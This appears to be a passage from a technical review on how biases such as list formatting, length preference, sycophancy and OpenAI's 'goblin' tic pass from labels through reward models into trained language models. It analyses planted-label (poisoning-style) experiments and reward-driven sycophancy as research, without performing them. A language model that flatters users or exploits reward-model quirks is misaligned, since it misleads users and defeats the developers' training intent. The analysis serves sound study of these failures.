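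The reward model roughly doubled the labeler's preference, and the policy moved somewhat further than the reward model's preference would predict. If each stage had only copied the one before, all three numbers would be 0.41.

This test works only if the optimizer came close to its optimum. If the same run had stopped halfway, with a shift of 0.85, the implied reward gap would have been 0.42. Early stopping would have hidden the reward model's amplification of the bias, and the policy would have looked like a nearly perfect copy of the labels. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the reward gap directly in the reward model, as well as the bias in the labels and the policy.

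### Comparison with the imitation baseline

A model that perfectly imitated the chosen answers would write lists 23.2% of the time, a shift of only 0.19 in log-odds. Imitation therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the shift in the invented run. The rest came from something that preference training added, but the test can't identify what.

The baseline also depends on how the developers built the pairs. Many pipelines draw several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. If the reward model favored lists and nothing else, the best of five answers from the hypothetical starting policy would contain a list 67% of the time. A trained policy that used lists in 65% of its answers would then count as copying its training data. The experimenter should therefore count how many of the chosen answers contain a list.

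### Varying the strength of optimization

When the labels and the reward model stay fixed, a difference between policies must come from optimization or chance. The log-odds identity predicts that the policy's log-odds rise linearly with $1/\beta$, with a slope equal to the reward gap. With a gap of 0.85, the invented policy would write lists in 27.6% of its answers at $\beta = 2$, 36.8% at $\beta = 1$, 57.6% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 88.1% at $\beta = 0.25$.

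The line should meet the start policy's log-odds when extended back to $1/\beta = 0$. If it meets the axis higher, something independent of the reward, such as drift in the algorithm, probably raised the rate in every run. A curved line would suggest that some runs stopped early, that a few answers have extreme rewards, or that the experimenter pooled prompts with very different start rates.

Best-of-N is a cheaper way to vary the strength of optimization because it requires no further training. Shapira and colleagues proved an exact formula for its effect. With $f$ marking list answers as before, and $U$ again the share of the start policy's answers that score no higher than a given one, the rate of lists changes by

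$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(f,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Each of the $N$ draws is equally likely to win, so the chance that a particular answer wins is $N$ times the chance that it is drawn first and beats the other $N-1$ draws. Each of those draws scores lower with probability $U$, so all of them do with probability $U^{N-1}$. Summing over the list answers gives $N$ times the average of $f\,U^{N-1}$. Without ties, $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of $U^{N-1}$ is $1/N$. Subtracting the original rate then leaves the covariance.

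For a yes-or-no feature, the formula becomes

$$N\,p(1-p)\,\Big(\overline{U^{N-1}}_{\text{with}} - \overline{U^{N-1}}_{\text{without}}\Big)$$

where the bars are averages over answers with and without the feature. It resembles the formula for KL-penalized training, but the weight depends on an answer's rank instead of its reward.

This difference can make a tiny preference look large. Suppose that 20% of answers have a list, that the reward depends only on whether an answer has one, and that the experimenter breaks ties at random. The winner then has a list unless all $N$ draws lack one, so the share of winners with a list is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59% at $N = 4$ and 97% at $N = 16$. These shares are the same whether a list adds ten points to the reward or a thousandth of a point.

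The size of the gap matters again once quality varies. Suppose quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a stretched upper tail, with a standard deviation of 1.28 points. If a list adds 0.405 points to the reward, best-of-N raises the rate to only 25% at $N = 4$ and 27% at $N = 16$, and the rate never exceeds 27.3%. With a normal distribution, which has a thinner upper tail, the rate would keep rising. Researchers therefore can't infer the reward gap from an increase under best-of-N unless they know how the rest of the reward is distributed.

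The direction can also change with $N$. In an earlier invented example, every list answer had a reward of 1, while other answers had a reward of 3 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N would raise the rate of lists to 86% at $N = 16$ and then lower it to 13% at $N = 256$, because large samples usually contain one of the rare answers with a reward of 3. Testing several values of $N$ is therefore worthwhile.

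### Predicting the direction from the reward

In their own best-of-N experiment, Shapira and colleagues used the reward gap on each prompt to predict whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of sycophancy tests, in which users suggest an answer or challenge the model's. For each prompt, they used system prompts to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128 answers.

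The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all the reward models and slightly higher when users challenged an earlier answer. Because the correcting answers had the higher reward on most prompts, an average over all prompts could have hidden the higher rewards for agreement on the rest.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model and counted how often the winning answer agreed with the user. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts tilted toward agreement and fell on the others, as predicted from the gaps. The prediction was based on answers from other models, so the result can't be just a restatement of the same scores.

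The experiment is good evidence that a fixed reward can push behavior in either direction. But because it doesn't examine the labels, it can't show whether the original labelers liked agreement or the reward models had learned their preferences incorrectly. Something other than agreement may also have caused the reward gap, since the system prompts produced answers that could differ in length, warmth and confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment.

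Some prompts may not have tested sycophancy. One sample prompt asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and one of the templates has the user suggest the correct answer. Sampling noise is a smaller concern. With 64 answers of each kind, the standard error of a gap is about 0.18 times the spread of rewards within each kind, so noise could misclassify only prompts with a small gap.

### Early attempts to split the gain

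*A Long Way to Go* (2023) estimated how much of a reward gain came from longer answers. It trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, sorted the answers from before and after training by length into 20-token groups, and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. The weighted average of these increases estimates the gain that didn't come from length, and the rest of the gain came from a shift toward longer answers.

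The share of the reward gain not due to length was 2% for WebGPT, a dataset of general questions, 27% for RLCD, which contains dialogues with synthetic labels, and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange. The longer answer was labeled as better in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 63.1% in RLCD and 59.6% in Stack Exchange. The labels were least skewed toward longer answers in WebGPT, but length accounted for the largest share of the reward gain there, so the labels alone evidently didn't determine how much the policy relied on length.

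This method attributes to length any reward for features that accompany it, such as extra useful facts in longer answers. For WebGPT and Stack Exchange, few groups contained many answers from both before and after training, so their estimates rest on limited overlap. The method splits only the reward, so it can't show how much of the change in length came from the labelers.

The same work varied the KL coefficient with each reward model held fixed. Weak optimization should give a third of the increase in length when the coefficient triples. The actual results were quite different:

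| Dataset | Start policy, tokens | Coefficient 0.04 | Coefficient 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The larger coefficient removed most of the increase for WebGPT but none of it for RLCD. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to a length limit. Real PPO runs may be far from the optimum, so an experimenter shouldn't judge the strength of optimization from the coefficient alone.

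### When $\beta$ stops controlling DPO

DPO has a different problem when labelers always agree. If the list wins every comparison in a pair, its log-odds of winning are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so no positive value of $\beta$ gives the gap a finite target. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the same problem arises for every pair if the network can memorize them.

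Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes their argument that DPO can overfit near-certain preferences and in effect ignore the KL term. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted and their alternative did not when they tested both on a synthetic bandit problem, a toy task without a language model.

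That alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds. A certain win then has a finite value. Its loss for one labeled pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

so training aims to raise the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by exactly $1/(2\beta)$. If the labeler sees the same pair many times and picks the list with probability $q$, the best compromise is $(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. For the invented labeler this is $0.1/\beta$, compared with $0.405/\beta$ under DPO. For a labeler who always picks the list it is $0.5/\beta$, while DPO has no limit. The same $\beta$ therefore means something different in the two methods.

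*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target, which strengthens the signal from pairs with a small true difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. A network that memorizes single labels could therefore learn a slight preference for lists as strongly as a decisive one. *Preference as Reward* adds that IPO's loss constrains only the ratio between two answers, so it may fail to keep the whole policy near its start.

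Researchers tracing a bias should record the number of passes through the data along with $\beta$, because two DPO runs with the same labels and the same $\beta$ can show quite different policy shifts if one trained longer.

### Varying the dose

The fourth test keeps the optimization fixed and changes the planted bias $b$. The experimenter plots the trained policy's log-odds against $b$. The slope is $1/\beta$ if the reward model learns the bias exactly and $2/\beta$ if it learns twice the bias. The intercept gives the effect of everything other than the planted bias, which the unbiased-labeler arm measures directly.

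This distinguishes two kinds of exaggeration that look the same in a single run. A reward model may multiply the preference in the labels, which makes the line steeper. Or it may score lists higher by an amount that doesn't depend on the labels, perhaps because lists are easy to detect and usually accompany good answers. This raises the whole line without changing its slope.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted preferences for lists and bold text and traced them from the labels through the reward model to the policy. They began with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and kept the 71,600 whose scores differed by more than one point. For the baseline reward model, they deleted every sample that contained the format under study.

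To plant a bias, they took answers with the format from seven open models, removed the format, and labeled the original as the better answer. They added small numbers of these pairs to the baseline data and trained a new reward model on each mixture. They then tested each reward model on 200 pairs made by the same removal process:

| Planted pairs as a share of the baseline data | Reward model scores the bold version higher | Reward model scores the list version higher |
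|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | no run | 79.5% |

The columns come from separate reward models, each trained with only one kind of planted pair. A 0.7% share of list pairs, at most about 500 pairs, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Most of the effect on lists appeared at the smallest dose, while the preference for bold text rose sharply only at the largest. With 200 test pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of four to seven points, so the small differences between the larger list doses could easily be noise.

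Planted pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and 77.5% is the preference they produced, so the hundredfold ratio between the two numbers doesn't measure amplification. After the deletions, the planted pairs were the only ones left that differed in whether they had the format, and the labels favored the format in all of them. The label tilt was therefore infinite at every dose. By that standard, the reward model learned a weaker preference than the labels contained, even at 88%.

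The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format preference from very few consistent examples, particularly when nothing else in the data contradicts them. To test whether the model also amplifies the preference, one could plant pairs in which the list wins only 60% of the time and check whether the average reward difference exceeds 0.405. The test pairs should come from a different rewriting process, because these reward models may partly have learned to recognize text stripped of its formatting.

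### From the planted pairs to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first used these reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used lists and bold text heavily. The chat model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers used offline DPO to train the chat model on the best and worst. They compared the baseline reward model with three others, one biased toward lists, one toward bold text, and one toward both.

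All four reward models raised the rates of both formats. The reward model with extra bold pairs led to more bold text than the baseline did, and the one with both biases led to more of both formats. These differences are the experiment's best evidence that the planted pairs changed the policy.

The rise under the baseline reward model needs another explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from the reward model's data isn't enough to remove the bias. But the baseline reward model had almost no preference for lists, choosing them in 51% of the test pairs. The start policy's better answers may have contained more lists, or DPO may have caused some drift. The reward model's 57.5% preference for bold text may also have contributed to the rise in bold text.

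Best-of-N sampling from the same starting policy gave similar results. With the doubly biased reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that as $N$ grew, the rate of bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the rate of lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The baseline reward model also raised both rates. If the reward had depended only on lists and every prompt had started with the same list rate, sampling four answers would have raised that rate to 97%, so the reward model clearly still ranked answers mostly by other things.

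For online training, they switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, another group's fine-tuned Llama model that used much less formatting, and kept the doubly biased reward model. Offline DPO used all 60,000 training prompts at once. Iterative DPO used three sets of 20,000, and after each round the updated policy wrote the answers for the next. PPO trained on fresh answers throughout. The table also includes two models that other groups had trained from the same checkpoint, with reward models that had no planted pairs:

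| Policy | Lists | Shift in log-odds | Bold text | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start policy | 27.0% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 0.79 | 4.2% | 2.47 |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 1.22 | 26.9% | 4.60 |
| PPO | 46.9% | 0.87 | 22.7% | 4.37 |
| Another group's iterative DPO, nothing planted | 48.7% | 0.95 | 41.5% | 5.25 |
| Another group's PPO, nothing planted | 57.4% | 1.30 | 7.9% | 3.13 |

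The scale affects which preference appears to have grown more. Under offline DPO, lists gained 17.8 percentage points and bold text gained 3.8. In log-odds, bold text moved about three times as far, although the reward model favored the two formats almost equally on the test pairs (83% and 80%). The log-odds for bold text are very uncertain, however. Its starting rate of 0.37% would be only three answers if measured on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

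Zhang and colleagues conclude that online training amplifies format biases more than offline training. The numbers clearly support this for bold text. For lists, iterative DPO also ended well above offline DPO, but PPO was only 2.1 points higher, which is less than one standard error with 805 prompts. Each row comes from a single training run, so the table can't show how much these rates vary between runs.

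After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO used the formats about as often as offline DPO did after 60,000, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was similar (20.7%, against 21.4% for offline DPO). Over the next two rounds, its win rate rose to 28.3% and then 33.1%, and formatting increased too. Online training may therefore have optimized the policy more in general, rather than amplifying format in particular. However, the win rate is a doubtful measure of quality here because GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, chose the bold version in 89.5% of the matched pairs, counting ties as half.

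The online and offline runs differed in their reference models as well as in the freshness of their answers. Iterative DPO replaced the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty applied only to the distance moved in that round. With an exact optimizer and the same reward gap in each round, three rounds at a KL coefficient of 0.1 would shift the log-odds as far as one round at 0.033, even if fresh answers brought no benefit.

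An experimenter could separate the two changes with an iterative arm that keeps the original reference model and an offline arm that resets it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar separation in theory by deriving IPO's optimal policy with the preferences, the way developers sample answers, and the reference policy as separate inputs.

PPO's initial KL coefficient was 0.01, a tenth of DPO's. For exact optimizers with the same reward, this would make the shift ten times as large. But the shift for lists was nearly the same, another sign that the nominal coefficients are a poor guide to how far these runs moved the policy. Comparing the arms at equal KL divergence from the original start policy would have been more informative.

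The strongest reason for caution comes from two models that other groups trained without any planted pairs. One used lists more often than all three of Zhang and colleagues' policies, and the other used bold text more often. Their reward models had learned from larger datasets, which may have contained format preferences, so these models are not proper unbiased arms. But they show that this starting policy can move just as far without the planted bias. An arm with the baseline reward model and the same starting checkpoint would have made the online results much easier to interpret.

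An imitation baseline would also have helped. The chosen answer in each DPO pair was the best of five according to a biased reward model, so the chosen answers may already have had many more lists than the starting policy's average. Counting those lists would have shown how much of the rise from 27.0% to 44.8% could have come from offline DPO copying the chosen answers directly.

### Splitting one policy shift into parts

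The invented run from the start of this section had a total shift of 2.01 in log-odds. The experimenter can split this into parts by starting from an ideal run and making the real run's changes one at a time:

| Step | Predicted or observed rate of lists | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start policy | 20.0% | |
| Faithful reward model, $\beta = 1$ | 27.3% | 0.41 |
| Change $\beta$ to 0.5 | 36.0% | 0.41 |
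| Replace the 60% preference with the reward model's 70% | 57.6% | 0.88 |
| Observed policy | 65.0% | 0.31 |

The 0.41 in the second row is the label tilt. Stronger optimization adds another 0.41, the reward model's exaggeration adds 0.88, and the remaining 0.31 is unexplained.

The split between optimization and exaggeration depends on the order of the steps. The reward model added 0.44 to the reward gap. At $\beta = 1$ this adds 0.44 to the policy's log-odds, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it adds twice as much. If the experimenter changes the reward model before changing $\beta$, the results are different:

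| Part of the shift | Change $\beta$ first | Change the reward model first |
|---|---|---|
| Label tilt | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Stronger optimization | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reward-model exaggeration | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Unexplained | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Neither order is more correct, so claiming that the reward model caused most of the shift would be misleading. A better report would list increases of 0.41 from stronger optimization alone, 0.44 from exaggeration alone, and a further 0.44 from combining them.

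Multiplying the contributions avoids the problem of order. The total shift is the label tilt of 0.405 multiplied by 2.09 for the reward model, 2 for $\beta$ and 1.18 for the remainder. But the factors become unstable when the label tilt is close to zero, and the remainder factor makes sense only if the unexplained part grows in proportion to the rest.

Starting from $\beta = 1$ is also a convention. Starting from $\beta = 2$ would reduce the part attributed to the labels to 0.20 and raise the part attributed to optimization to 0.61. An experimenter who treats the exact optimum at the run's own $\beta$ as copying would count both parts as copying and only the exaggeration and the remainder, 1.19 in total, as amplification.

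### Which arms explain the remainder

The unexplained 0.31 may be partly noise. With 500 separate prompts for each policy, its standard error is at least 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.60 before allowing for variation between training runs. A small error in the reward gap could also account for it. If the reward model's preference on the policy's own answers were 73% instead of 70%, the unexplained amount would fall to about zero. The experimenter should therefore measure the reward gap again on answers from the trained policy before starting new runs.

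If the remainder is real, the unbiased-labeler arm is the best place to look for it. Suppose this arm, also at $\beta = 0.5$, raises the rate of lists from 20% to 25.2%. This is a shift of 0.30, so almost all of the remainder would have appeared without the labeler's bias. Random-label runs can then narrow down the cause. If they also end near 25%, the training algorithm probably causes the rise. If they stay near 20%, a link between lists and quality is a more likely explanation.

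The unbiased arm also tests the 0.88 that the decomposition attributed to exaggeration. If the reward model multiplies the labeler's preference by 2.09, an unbiased labeler gives it nothing to multiply, so only the remainder should appear and the policy would end at about 25%. If the reward model instead adds 0.44 for lists regardless of the labels, the unbiased arm would end at about 45%. The biased arm ends at 65% in both cases.

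If the labeler is a formula, another arm can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labeler's own score, quality plus 0.405 for a list, at the same $\beta$. A final rate near 36% would mean that the remainder depends on the learned reward model. A rate near 43% would mean that the remainder appears even without a reward model, and the experimenter would then look for its cause in the start policy or the optimizer.

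Other labelers have no formula, so the experimenter would have to correct the reward model instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalized any correlation between the quality output and the format. This reduced the preference for lists on matched pairs from 92.5% to 54%, while accuracy on other comparisons stayed about the same or improved. Deleting all the formatted pairs had a similar effect on the bias but removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not train policies against the corrected reward model. Such a correction can change other behaviors, as the length-penalty experiments showed.

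The remainder can be near zero even when the decomposition is wrong, because two errors can cancel. For example, the optimizer may stop short of its target while a link between lists and quality raises the rate by the same amount. Running the biased and unbiased arms at two values of $\beta$ can reveal this, since the errors are unlikely to cancel equally well in all four runs.

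## Tracing a bias that nobody planted

The experiments described so far start from a bias that the experimenter chose. Developers of a released model often have to start from a habit they notice in the model and find which of many labels, rewards and reused datasets produced it. They have no unbiased arm for comparison, because nobody knew in advance which bias to leave out.

When nobody planted the bias, an investigator can often show that some part of the training favored it, but showing that the policy would not have learned it without that part is much harder. Several causes may have acted in the same run, and the investigator chooses which one to test only after seeing the result.

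### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

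The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. Many appeared in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This narrowed the search, but an instruction to be playful might produce goblins even without a reward for them.

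OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, so differences between tasks couldn't distort the result. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

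Chance is an unlikely explanation. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creature words. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favor the words in about one audit in 75. An investigator who searched through 20 such rewards would find at least one result like this about a quarter of the time. Here, though, the concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers had already given reason to suspect the Nerdy reward.

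The comparison can't show what the reward favored. Answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would separate the two, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Either preference would make goblins more common. The difference matters for the repair, because a reward for playfulness would keep encouraging other whimsical words after the goblins were gone. OpenAI did find a whole family of further tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

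### The links that nobody tested

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared in both groups during training and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy answers to the rest.

Transfer is plausible because the same network writes both kinds of answer. But a cause acting on every prompt would also produce equal proportional growth, since for a rare word that is an equal shift in log-odds. The cause could have been another reward that scored whimsy slightly higher, or drift in the training algorithm.

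GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it used words like "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had reused model-written answers in later supervised training, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples containing these two words. This suggests a loop in which a reward makes a word more common in one model's answers, those answers enter the next training set, and the next model learns the word by imitation. The examples show that this could have happened, but not how much they contributed.

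*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a way to study the imitation step with a planted habit. It had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 user messages from a public dataset under a prompt that began like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and required a goblin in every answer, then kept only the answers that complied. An experimenter can mix a known number of such answers into ordinary training data and measure how often the trained model mentions goblins under other prompts. This would give a dose–response curve for imitation alone, though GPT-5.5 might respond differently.

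The reward's preference has the most direct evidence of any link in OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI infers from timing and correlation that this preference caused the rise, that the rise transferred to other prompts, and that reused answers strengthened it. It reports no run that repeated the training without the Nerdy reward. If goblin mentions had stayed at their starting rate in such a run, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, that would have shown that the reward caused both increases. An increase without the prompt would have shown that something else contributed.

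The repairs can't replace this run. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers, but moving the Nerdy users to other settings would have removed about two thirds of the mentions without any change to the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. If a later model mentions few goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so in Codex it received an instruction to avoid the creatures. Counts from Codex will therefore understate the habit.

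### Scoring each label's influence

OpenAI could search for a word, but a preference for long or flattering answers may be spread over thousands of labels, none of which looks wrong by itself. Influence functions estimate how much each label contributed to a trained model's behavior without retraining the model for each label.

Suppose that a reward model has parameters $\theta$, that $\ell_i$ is its loss on labeled pair $i$, and that $Q(\theta)$ is the quantity to explain. Giving pair $i$ slightly more weight in training would move the parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of $Q$ gives the resulting change in $Q$, per unit of added weight:

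$$I_i = -\,\nabla Q^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Min and colleagues let $Q$ be the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted labels. A positive score then means that more weight on pair $i$ would make the model worse at predicting those labels. The score cannot be calculated exactly for a large network, so they approximated $H^{-1}$ and compressed the gradients. The compression reduced the storage needed for 100,000 pairs from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes.

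They tested the method by planting biases and then searching for them. For length, they chose 20% of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and made the longer answer the winner in each. This changed only 6.56% of the labels, because the longer answer had often won already. For sycophancy, they reversed 4.17% of the labels, choosing from pairs whose winning answer was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, according to two model judges. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won.

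The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
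| Distance from the trusted pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the trusted pairs (nearest neighbors) | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found more of the planted labels than either model, although the advantage over GPT-4o on length was only about 5%.

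These baselines leave out a simple length rule, flagging every pair in which the longer answer won. The rule would catch every planted label. In the validation data, the longer answer won 57% of the time. At that rate, the rule would also flag about 61% of the untouched labels, giving an AUC of about 0.70, which is higher than all four baselines in the table. Influence functions still beat this rule, but by less than they beat the baselines in the table.

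An AUC of 0.8 also leaves many false alarms when planted labels are rare. To catch 80% of the planted length labels, an investigator would have to flag about a third of the untouched ones, and only one flagged label in seven would be planted. For sycophancy, about one flagged label in sixteen would be planted.

Some of those false alarms may be real biases that were in the data from the start. To check, Min and colleagues computed the scores on the original labels. Four people, two of them from the research team, then judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs without knowing the original labels. When the length set was the trusted set, the judges disagreed with 47 of the high-scoring labels and 13 of the random ones. With the sycophancy set, the numbers were 55 and 33. The scores help find questionable labels, although a label can be questionable for reasons unrelated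 to length or flattery.

### What the trusted labels decide

The method depends heavily on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues replaced trusted pairs in which the shorter answer had won with pairs in which the longer one had, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202, nearly reversing the result. So the investigator decides which preference counts as a bias by choosing the trusted labels. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data; with pairs from another dataset, the AUC was 0.620.

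Min and colleagues also reversed the labels with the most harmful scores and trained new reward models. In the length experiment, accuracy on the trusted pairs rose from 49.9% to as much as 64.1%, compared with 58.5% for a model trained on the original labels. But the same trusted pairs had determined which labels to reverse, so part of this improvement came from the selection itself. On pairs in which the longer answer had won, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of all the validation pairs, no better than guessing. The length result is therefore weak evidence that the corrections produced a better reward model. Min and colleagues did not train any policies, so they could not show that the corrections changed a model's answers.

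To trace a habit such as mentioning goblins, an investigator could choose a different $Q$, such as the average reward difference between matched answers with and without the word. The scores would then rank labels by how much each one raised that difference, and the investigator would not need trusted labels. The formula allows this, but Min and colleagues did not test it. Each score estimates the effect of a small change in one label's weight. Removing thousands of labels at once may have a different effect, so the investigator would still have to retrain the reward model to measure it.

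### A reward with readable weights

An ordinary reward model doesn't reveal which features it favors. An investigator can instead build the reward from human-readable features, much as in the regressions on label features described earlier. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave. They turned the constitution into 329 separately scored behaviors and used the 89 that varied enough to be informative or that they wanted to adjust.

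Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B served as labelers. Each model had the full constitution in its prompt and ranked several answers to the same question by how well they followed it. Each also scored the answers on the 89 behaviors. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a reward for each model, the weighted sum of its behavior scores that best predicted its rankings.

To measure sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and scored how much closer the original verdict was than the new one to what the user wanted to hear. They didn't count praise itself as sycophancy because praise can be deserved.

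The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three labelers were given the same principles, so written instructions evidently don't determine what a labeler rewards. The positive weight is still only an association. The reward sums scores for 89 overlapping behaviors, so the weight could reflect something that accompanies sycophancy in Gemma's answers and that the other scores measure poorly.

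Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward for bending toward the user's wishes, or deliberately away from them. For each training prompt, they picked the answer with the highest adjusted reward and fine-tuned each model on those answers. To measure the result, they had the models rate the same text for a user who liked it and one who disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained, partly because errors in the scores let sycophantic answers through.

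This shows that the penalty works, but not that the positive weight had made Gemma sycophantic, since the penalty also worked on GPT-OSS, whose fitted reward already discouraged sycophancy. To test the cause, one would train Gemma once on the fitted reward and once on a copy with only the sycophancy weight set to zero. Gaebler and colleagues came close with a second reward that allowed no positive weights on undesirable behaviors, but they refitted all the weights, so others may have changed too. They also trained only one model per setting. They used supervised learning on selected answers, and reinforcement learning might give different results.

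### A bias that the features can't express

A readable reward can reveal only what its features describe, and the 329 behaviors probably did not include "mentions goblins". Another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues shows how a bias can escape notice in this way. The models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a male or female name. The researchers planted a gender bias by reversing labels that went against the stereotype, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

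With ordinary reward models, the trained policies made more stereotyped job recommendations as the dose rose. They also made more stereotyped movie recommendations, although the planted labels concerned only jobs. With the readable reward, the policies changed little. One of that reward's features measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which job fit the stereotype, so the reward had little way to learn the bias.

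This helps prevent a bias but makes one harder to find. At the highest dose, every job label followed the stereotype, yet an investigator looking at the weights might have seen nothing unusual. The comparison somewhat favored the readable reward. Its 200 biased pairs were mixed with about 600 unbiased rankings from other tasks, while the researchers fine-tuned existing ordinary reward models on 400 biased pairs alone. Before trusting the weights, an investigator should check how well the readable reward predicts the labels. If an ordinary reward model predicts them much better, the labels probably contain a preference that the features miss.

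### Biases from the labelers' working conditions

Some causes of bias may leave no trace in the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labelers working under strain, perhaps after hours of reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. Their paper is a framework for an audit and contains no measurements of labelers or models.

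If they are right, a model trained on such labels should be unusually quick to validate feelings when a user describes grief or loneliness, but not when the user asks a factual question. A model that developers had trained to be warm in general would be warmer everywhere. Outsiders can measure this difference, but they can't infer the cause from it, because a company might have wanted extra comfort for grieving users.

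Identifying the cause requires records of who gave each label and when, what that person had read before, how long they had been working, and when the guidelines changed. Normally only companies and their contractors have these records. If there is no record of what labelers had read, timestamps can show the length of a session, and the share of recent prompts that were sensitive can serve as a proxy for exposure. An auditor would look for preferences that shift during a session, or that shift for many labelers at once. Agreement between labelers doesn't rule out a bias, since people working under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction.

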